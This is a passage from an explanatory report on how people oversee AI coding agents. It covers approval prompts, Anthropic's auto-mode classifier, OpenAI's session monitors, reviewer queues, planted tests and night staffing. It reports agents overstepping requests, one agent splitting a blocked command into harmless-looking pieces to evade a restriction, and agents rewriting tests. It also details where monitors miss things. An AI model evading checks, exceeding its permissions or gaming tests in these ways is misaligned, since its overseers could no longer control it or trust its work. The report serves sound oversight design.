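|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence on their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

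From the first row to the last, d′ rises from about 1.26 to 1.77 and the criterion falls from 0.75 to 0.19, meaning the volunteers with the fullest requests were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and also more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from summarising it in a sentence could be due to chance. Better requests also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the 70 requests in an average session would take almost 40 minutes.

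In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action refused 60% of these seven actions.

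The volunteers in both studies saw far more bad requests than anyone would at work, and they made at most 18 decisions. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions such as "call the airport", which are much easier to judge than shell commands. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the studies' results and Anthropic's 13.6%, though no one has tested the effect of each difference separately.

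Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for the shift from approving to watching described earlier. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar period, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

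Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight. This is partly right, but some of their extra interruptions only replace refusals, since someone who approves every step can refuse one and has little need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither the interruption rate nor these reasons show how often users stop something dangerous.

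Baumann and colleagues found somewhat fewer interruptions, in 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Much more often, after about 46% of prompts, users waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They were checking the results, but only after the agent had acted. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite. The developers in this sample had chosen to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, so these figures probably don't hold for everyone.

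Developers who read an agent's code carefully do not seem to read its approval requests much more carefully than others do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. These are self-reports from volunteers, and knowing about incidents probably didn't cause the carelessness. Still, the results give little reason to hope that warning people will make them read more carefully.

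Some users turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Any alternative to repeated approval should therefore be compared with current practice, in which users often check nothing.

### Asking less often

The most direct way to reduce approval requests is to limit what the agent can reach. An engineer can run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment that contains only the files it needs and may have no internet connection. The agent can then do anything inside without asking. But someone has to set up the sandbox and change it whenever the agent needs something new. The sandbox also has to be properly sealed, unlike the test environment in the Anthropic incidents described earlier.

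Software can choose the permissions for each task, but it makes mistakes too. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares AI models that do this. One small, specially trained model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku did so in 11%. A user can correct this in a minute during the day, but an agent that lacks a permission at 11 p.m. may get nothing done until morning.

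Another option is to approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. People do seem to engage with plans. Besides the 39% rejection rate, Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a finished plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. But the agent may not follow its plan. The invoice agent, for example, could have had an excellent plan before it read the supplier's note. A plan can also be too vague to rule out harm. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four agents asked to tidy up some files deleted an old settings file that they should have left alone. Approving a plan therefore works best if software also stops the agent when it departs from the plan. No published study measures how many harmful actions plan approval prevents.

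A company could also ask people only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. If the same rate held for coding agents, a user would get about one request in an average session instead of 70. The estimate comes from Claude's reading of single actions by many kinds of agents, so it is only a rough guide.

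These actions can be hard to recognise. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one can leak it permanently. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete data, and simulated rules that banned one kind of action at a time. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. People can also answer badly when the right request reaches them. In Yan's simulated day, 12 of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, although the deletion was not part of its task.

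Yan also tested whether people could settle such questions in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people who were asked about every action approved 40%. As a result, the rules blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that any request they still received was acceptable, although the study can't confirm this. Late recruits all went into the group with rules, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

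### Letting a second model decide

Auto mode makes this decision for the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because these actions change nothing or are easy to reverse. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

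The classifier first makes a quick pass that blocks anything doubtful, then a second pass that reasons more carefully about whatever the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff used, the second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases.

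When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user, or ends the session if the agent is running without a user interface.

How often auto mode misses danger depends heavily on the test.

| Test of auto mode | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what staff had asked for (March 2026) | 52 | 17% |
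| Invented attempts to leak data (March 2026) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers (August 2026) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Not published | 7% |
| An outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests | Not given | Up to 81% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites the 81% and adds that 36.8% of actions in the external testing fell outside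 the classifier's scope. Deliberately ambiguous requests are harder than ordinary work, but vague instructions are common enough for this result to matter.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain some of the gap.

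Anthropic also found that none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode prevents hijacking, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models with permission checks turned off.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that would still have gone through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A second model also lacks information that the user has but hasn't typed, such as which table the finance team needs on Monday. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so many users will never have deliberately chosen to give up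 manual approval.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on long coding sessions supports this, but Yan's results are a reason not to apply the argument everywhere. Yan found that having a person approve each action blocked more excessive actions than either alternative, including one in which a model correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the user. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer interruptions.

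A company can combine these methods for overnight work, although nobody has yet tested the combination. An engineer could approve the plan before going home and give the agent a copy of the database, with a password that works only on the copy. A second model would check the agent's commands during the night. Any irreversible action, such as changing the live database, would wait until morning, when the engineer would see the original instructions and the action's full effect. If the second model blocked three commands in a row, the software would pause the agent without waking the engineer, because a paused agent loses time but does no further damage.

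## Reviewing flagged work and testing the reviewers

People can check most of an agent's overnight work only after it is done, and they usually see only the small part that an AI model has flagged.

### How a session reaches a reviewer

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it monitors its own coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as of March 2026. After an agent finished a session, GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. Within 30 minutes it gave the session a category and a severity grade, and it sent suspicious sessions to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams.

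In five months the system read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which one person could read. But that number depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for "moderate", so it is a poor measure of how much went wrong. The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so if an agent copied private data ten minutes into an eight-hour session, the alert could arrive more than eight hours after the copying, and someone would still have to open it.

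Review that comes too late to stop one incident can still prevent the next. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction by splitting a suspicious command into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI found that the wording of the agent's standing instructions had encouraged this. Changing the wording made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own. This is weak evidence that it works well, since employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary work. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in coverage, including reinforcement learning runs that were unmonitored when testing began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier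 model misalignment* (2026) says the company has since extended monitoring to such runs for its most capable models.

OpenAI's later publications describe a system that acts sooner and puts more software between the agent and the reviewer. In July, after a long-running model had worked around its restrictions, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) introduced a monitor that runs during a session. It can pause the agent and ask the user to look more closely, and the user can let the agent continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often. Checking during the session is much faster than waiting for it to end, but it makes the first reviewer the user, who wants the task finished.

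By October, OpenAI had four automatic layers before the human response. The first was a set of activation probes, small programs that look for warning signs in the model's internal calculations. The second was a model that reviewed the work, the third was an agent that investigated it, and the fourth was a further automated investigation.

OpenAI also monitors some customers' agents. Its guide for those customers, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent has been proven to have disobeyed. The agent may have finished the action before the flag appears, and stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. The person responsible therefore has to compare what the agent did with what they wanted and check for changes it already made.

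People review very little of what the monitors check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to people for review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after other software has filtered and summarised the flags.

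Because so few cases reach people, the automatic grading is important. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had several of OpenAI's models grade problems in ChatGPT conversations from 0 to 7. The more capable models agreed better with human experts. Anthropic has tried having Claude itself assess each conversation and prioritize it for human review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, found that this caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. But the classifier is also an AI model, and the 94% figure leaves out any harmful conversations it missed.

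### How many reviewers a queue needs

If each of Anthropic's weekly flags took 15 minutes to review, reading all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours, or 625 people working 40 hours a week. Reading 50 takes 12.5 hours. Most organisations will want something in between, and they can estimate how many reviewers they need from the number of cases that arrive per hour and the time each one takes:

share of time occupied = (cases per hour × hours per case) ÷ number of reviewers

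It is tempting to aim for 100%, since a reviewer with nothing to read looks like a waste of money. But cases don't arrive evenly. For a single reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = time per case × share occupied ÷ (1 − share occupied)

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, and that most are quick to review while a few take very long. With an average of 15 minutes per case, it gives these results:

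| Cases per hour | Share of time occupied | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 45 minutes |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 3.8 | 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 3 cases an hour to 3.6 adds a fifth to the work but triples the wait, because a reviewer can only work off a backlog in the time left over from new cases. If a burst of flags adds an extra hour of reading, a reviewer who is normally busy 50% of the time clears it in two hours, but one who is busy 90% of the time takes ten, and another burst will probably arrive before then.

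Sharing a queue shortens waits because one reviewer can keep taking cases while the other is stuck on a difficult one. With two reviewers sharing a queue, each 90% occupied, a case would wait about 64 minutes on average. Flags about agents tend to arrive in bursts, so real waits will be longer than the formula predicts. About 75% occupancy seems a sensible limit for planning.

The queue is even more uneven when no one reviews cases overnight. Two cases an hour around the clock is 48 a day, or 12 hours of reading. Two reviewers who each work eight hours in the daytime can handle that while busy 75% of the time, but they will find 32 cases waiting every morning. With new cases still arriving, they need more than five hours to catch up, so they should start with the most severe. Any case that can't wait until morning should trigger an alarm instead of going into the queue.

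Some teams never catch up. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. An overloaded team may also keep waiting times short by reading faster, and then the overload shows up only as missed problems. Deciding in advance which cases to drop, and keeping a record of them, is safer.

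Reviewers can also save time by reading less of each case. Conklin and colleagues propose that software decide whether to file a case without human review, show a person only its riskiest step, or request a full audit. They have not tested this, and a reviewer who sees one step at a time would have trouble recognising a command split into harmless-looking pieces.

### Reading work that nobody flagged

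Reviewers who read only flagged sessions never learn what the monitor misses. The simplest way to find out is to read a random sample of the sessions it did not flag.

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all unflagged sessions were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by the sample size.

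In a company with 10,000 sessions a night, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 bad sessions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 sessions and finding no bad ones, which takes 750 hours at 15 minutes each. In the earlier example, where 10 sessions in 10,000 needed action and the monitor missed one, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including the missed session.

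Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare disasters, but it is much better at finding common faults that no monitor was set up to detect, such as agents regularly reaching plausible results by a wrong method. If 2 of the 300 sessions had such a fault, the best estimate of its rate would be 0.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 2.4%. The team could also use the two real examples to improve the monitor.

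The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit after 300 clean sessions rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random. Software should draw it, since a busy person will tend to pick short sessions. A team can sample more heavily from agents with access to live systems, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate of bad sessions.

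Reading ten sessions a day would take two and a half hours daily and produce a sample of 300 in a month. Because the result would cover the whole month, it might not show that a monitor got worse in the last week.

Sampling sessions at random also reduces employees' privacy, because people then read some of their colleagues' ordinary work. OpenAI shows people only the sessions that look problematic, partly to avoid this. A company that does sample at random could remove names from the records and tell employees that any session might be read.

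### Why reviewers miss rare problems

Almost every session in a random sample is harmless, and that alone makes reviewers more likely to miss the harmful ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

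This differs from the vigilance decrement because it depends on how rare the targets are, not on how long someone has been working. People who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In further experiments in 2007, Wolfe's group found that participants' criterion for reporting a target had become stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic over several months, so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

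Reading an agent's log is quite different from searching a picture, but there is some evidence from text. In a 2018 study by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, people handling simulated office email detected a smaller share of the dangerous attachments when these were rarer.

Making people slow down did not solve the problem in Wolfe's experiments. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect nearly disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggested that many misses came from responding too fast. But when Michael Van Wert and colleagues used more realistic images of luggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Letting reviewers reopen a case takes almost no resources and is worth doing, but it will not be enough.

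A short burst of practice did work in Wolfe's 2007 experiments. Targets were common during the practice, and people learned at once whether they had been right. They then kept a more suitable criterion for a while after targets became rare again. A reviewer could start the day with a few minutes of old cases, half of them bad, and see the correct answer after each one. This will probably also produce more false alarms, since it changes only the criterion and not how well the reviewer can tell bad cases from good ones.

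The monitor partly determines how rare bad cases are among the sessions a reviewer sees. In the earlier example of a monitor that flagged few harmless sessions, almost half the flags were real, so this effect would be small in the flagged queue. It would be largest in the random sample.

### Planted tests

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so for decades airports have used software called threat image projection to insert pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Screeners who press the threat button see a message that it was a test, and those who let the bag pass see a message that they missed a threat. The software records the result either way, and the screener checks the real bag before moving on.

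The method makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real work, and lets managers estimate how many threats they miss. A laboratory experiment by Jeremy Schwark and colleagues in 2012 suggests that the feedback matters. People caught more rare targets when a computer sometimes told them, falsely, that they had just missed one.

The records have also helped with planning shifts. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed such tests at an airport in 2016 and found that detection dropped during longer spells at the screen when bags arrived quickly.

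Showing that the tests help screeners catch real weapons is harder, because nobody knows how many get through. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports had used threat image projection for years. These failures show that good results on a familiar test can coexist with terrible results on an unfamiliar one. They don't prove that the X-ray tests are useless, because the investigators were testing whole checkpoints, including body scanners and hand searches.

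For agents, the equivalent is an invented record of a harmful session, which developers already need to test their software. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people graded agents' records for signs that the agent had obtained the answers to its test. They found very few violations in most of the benchmarks, so the researchers generated artificial ones. Many of OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts also came from deliberate tests, but the March figures do not include how many of those the human reviewers judged correctly.

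Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted problems. That is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 92%, so a colleague who catches 27 of 30 might be better or just luckier. If the first reviewer caught 240 of 300, the interval would narrow to between 75% and 84%. At one planted test per reviewer per working day, 30 tests take six weeks and 300 take more than a year. An organisation can therefore estimate its team's overall catch rate much sooner than it can estimate any one reviewer's with the same precision.

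The tests should include harmless sessions that look suspicious, so that the organisation can count false alarms as well as misses.

Test cases should also enter at the start of the chain. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, a later filter keeps 90% of those, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the ones that remain, the whole chain catches about 65%. Testing the reviewer alone would give a rate of 80%, and testing the monitor alone would give 90%.

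Planted tests can do harm if people handle them carelessly. Someone who mistakes a test for a real incident might shut down a customer's service, so a second person needs to know which cases are fake. Reviewers may also start to dismiss strange cases as tests, which is a good reason to have them finish the normal procedure before they learn whether a case was planted. The tests can only contain tricks that somebody has thought of. Real incidents, with the details changed, are probably the best source of new tests.

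### Two readers, or one reader and an AI

If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of problems will get past both. In practice their mistakes overlap, because some problems are hard for everybody. A second reading also doubles the work, so a team that was 45% occupied would be 90% occupied, and reviews would be delayed.

Breast screening offers the best test of whether AI can replace a second reader. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This cut the number of readings by 44%, according to interim results.

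Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two readers, without significantly more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, including those the readers had missed, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

AI support did improve detection, but the 80.5% figure is easy to overinterpret because the trial counted a cancer as missed only if it appeared before the next screening. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, while 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. Screening with AI support therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other additional cancers may have been caught years early, and some may never have caused any trouble.

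The most important detail for reviewing agents' work is that at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. The trial supports using AI to decide where a second person should look, but it is not evidence for a system in which people never see 99.99% of the cases. An organisation could copy the Swedish arrangement for a small class of sessions, such as those in which an agent changed a live system, by having one person read all of them and a second person read the riskiest.

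Reviewers also have to judge independently of the software. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A reviewer who sees "severity: low" before opening the log is in the same position. It would be better to record the reviewer's judgement before showing the monitor's, and to have a third person settle serious disagreements. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for the random sample and the most serious cases.

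### Signs that a reviewer isn't paying attention

Planted tests accumulate slowly, so organisations also look for quicker signs of careless review. The most useful is probably whether reviewers spend longer on harder cases. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that the length of an AI model's reasoning predicts both a case's difficulty and how long a person takes to review it. A reviewer who spends two minutes on every case has time to read a 500-word log but not a 10,000-word one, which would take 40 minutes at an ordinary reading speed.

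| Measure | Possible sign of inattention | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It doesn't increase with the length or difficulty of the case | An expert may know where to look, and a slow reviewer may be on the phone |
| Parts of the record opened | The reviewer decides after seeing only the summary | Opening a log is not the same as reading it |
| Agreement with the monitor | The reviewer has not disagreed in months | The monitor may be right |
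| The same case shown twice | The two verdicts differ | The reviewer may have learned something in between, or may remember the case |
| Changes during a shift | Reviews get faster and find fewer problems | The urgent cases may have come first |
| Written reasons | The same sentence appears under every case | An AI model can write a different one each time |

None of these measures would detect a reviewer who works hard but looks at the wrong things. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who made the same assumptions could spend 20 minutes on a case and still miss an agent that had departed from its plan or rewritten the tests. Planting those two problems in test cases would show whether a team's reviewers make these assumptions.

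The measures also stop working once people know that their pay or job depends on them. A reviewer who has to spend at least ten minutes on each case can leave the case open for ten minutes without reading it. When a pattern looks suspicious, managers should check the reviewer's results on planted tests from the same period. If a reviewer has become twice as fast and still catches as many planted problems, the most likely explanation is experience. If the reviewer now catches fewer, they may need rest, training or a shorter queue.

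## Staffing nights and weekends

Training runs and agents can go wrong at any hour, but a 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week. To staff the rest, an organisation first needs to know how many agents one person can supervise.

### How many agents one person can supervise

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. They calculate it from how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level (neglect time) and how long a person then needs to get it going again (interaction time).

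fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If an agent runs for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 3, or ten. Ten such agents would keep one person busy for the whole shift. If people should be busy at most 70% of the time, the limit is seven agents per person.

The 70% ceiling comes from experiments with military simulators. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost track of the situation. Performance fell noticeably once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites other research with the same result. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple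 Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings) reports an experiment with 74 people in which vehicles waited longer for attention the busier their operators were, so the decline does not start suddenly at 70%. Nobody has measured the ceiling for people who read agents' logs.

Even seven is optimistic, because the formula assumes that help arrives the moment an agent needs it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time:

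fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits three minutes on average, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. In a simulation where each person supervised four armed drones, including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. When the drones ran themselves and operators dealt only with exceptions, the cut was still 36%. A good alarm should shorten the delay before operators notice.

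An alarm can't help when several agents need the same person at once. If seven agents each need attention 10% of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more will need it together about 15% of the time. When a shared tool fails, all seven stop at the same time, and the last one waits 18 minutes for help. Anthropic had a failure of this kind when it ran about 100 agents on one machine. More than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

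Fan-out also depends on the supervisor. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and finds that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out. An engineer who checks the 27-minute agent every ten minutes can supervise about four of them. Switching between agents also takes effort, since the engineer has to remember what each one was doing. For this reason, Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction time to rise as people took on more robots. Programmers who run several coding agents at once described the same burden in interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026). Sixteen developers then tried a tool that tracks the sessions and reported being comfortable with more agents at a time.

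Many deployed agents need attention much more often than the one in the example. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step took 30 seconds and each intervention three minutes, one person could handle fewer than three such agents at once. An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much attention it needs. In another study the paper cites, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

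Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far fan-out can rise when software does the checking. In September 2026, one researcher and dozens of agents finished a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. If "dozens" means 36 and the researcher was busy 70% of the time, each agent got about 70 seconds of attention an hour. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the work as largely autonomous. Two months later, Martin reported that one lead agent and 999 helpers had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them.

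This does not mean that one person can oversee 1,000 ordinary agents. These agents needed little human attention because of what Anthropic had set up beforehand. The agents could use proof-checking software to check whether each step was valid, which no program can do for a marketing plan. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed all the agents' actions.

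With a limit of seven agents per person, the example company would need 43 people on duty at once to cover its 300 agents. One person covering all 300 while staying under 70% utilization could give each agent at most 8.4 seconds an hour, so an agent that needs three minutes of help could ask only about once every 21 hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures to expect from large groups of agents. At night, most agents must therefore be able to finish, or pause safely, without asking anyone.

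### From posts to people

A post is one position that somebody must fill at all times. A 40-hour weekly contract comes to 2,080 hours a year. Subtracting 25 days of holiday, 10 public holidays, 5 days of sickness and 5 days of training leaves 1,720 working hours, or about 33 a week.

people per post = 168 ÷ 33 = 5.1

Two people on duty at all times would take 10.2 employees, and the 43 supervisors above would take about 220. Covering one post only outside office hours takes 128 ÷ 33, or 3.9 people, so nights and weekends account for most of the staff needed. Longer shifts do not change these numbers, because the hours to fill stay the same. A half-hour overlap at each of three daily shift changes raises the number of people needed for one round-the-clock post from 5.1 to 5.4.

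Six people is a realistic minimum for staffing a single post around the clock. A team of five would be short-handed from the start, and one resignation would leave the rest working overtime for months.

### Staffed watch, on-call duty or several time zones

An organisation can keep someone awake at the screens (a staffed watch), let people sleep and page them when necessary (on-call), or pass the work between offices in different time zones.

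| | Staffed watch | On-call from home | Two offices far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Seconds to a few minutes | 5 to 30 minutes, plus time to wake up fully | As for a watch or on-call, but the person is awake |
| People | About 5.1 per post | At least 8, who also do other work | At least 5 per office for on-call, who also do other work |
| Fatigue | Regular night work | Broken sleep | Some early or late hours |
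| Main drawback | Cost, and long quiet stretches | Slow and groggy responses | More handovers, and weekends still need cover |

On-call engineers who keep Google's services running typically have 5 minutes to respond for urgent services and 30 minutes for others, according to Google's *Being On-Call*. Google's *On-Call* explains that an engineer with a five-minute limit has to stay within reach of a charged, connected laptop and cannot travel, while one with 30 minutes can run a quick errand.

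Google wants its engineers to spend at most 25% of their time on call. With two people on call at once, one of them as backup, a single office needs at least eight engineers. The second guide sets a minimum of five per office when several offices share the work. It then adds one person per office to allow for long breaks, which raises the minimum to nine at a single office or six at each of several.

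Another limit is two incidents per 12-hour shift, because Google found that an incident takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause, writing a report and fixing the underlying bugs. Most shifts should have no incidents. These limits come from experience and simple arithmetic, not experiments. Two incidents would be far too many for somebody who has to work the next morning.

Having too few incidents is also a problem, because engineers lose touch with the system. Google wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter. Even then, a training run as well automated as Llama 3's could have too few incidents to keep its engineers in practice, so they would also need to practice on old failures, as suggested earlier.

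Offices in different time zones can remove most night work. Zurich and California, where Google has had teams, are nine hours apart. If the Zurich team covers 07:00 to 19:00 local time, the California team covers 10:00 to 22:00, and nobody is on duty in the middle of the night. A company is unlikely to open a second office for this reason, but one that already has two should probably try this first.

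The choice also depends on how quickly harm becomes permanent. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building oversight rules into agent software, compares the expected wait for a person with how long an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the company has to add staff, send people fewer cases or block the action. When nobody can answer in time, the software treats the request as refused. This is a sensible default for nights, since otherwise unanswered requests would go through without human approval when people are slowest to respond.

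### The evidence on night work

Injury records are a better guide to how much riskier night work is than the famous disasters that writers on shift work often begin with. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* lists the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among the accidents that people have partly attributed to fatigue from long night hours. A list like this can't show how much riskier nights are, because it leaves out all the nights on which tired people made no serious mistake.

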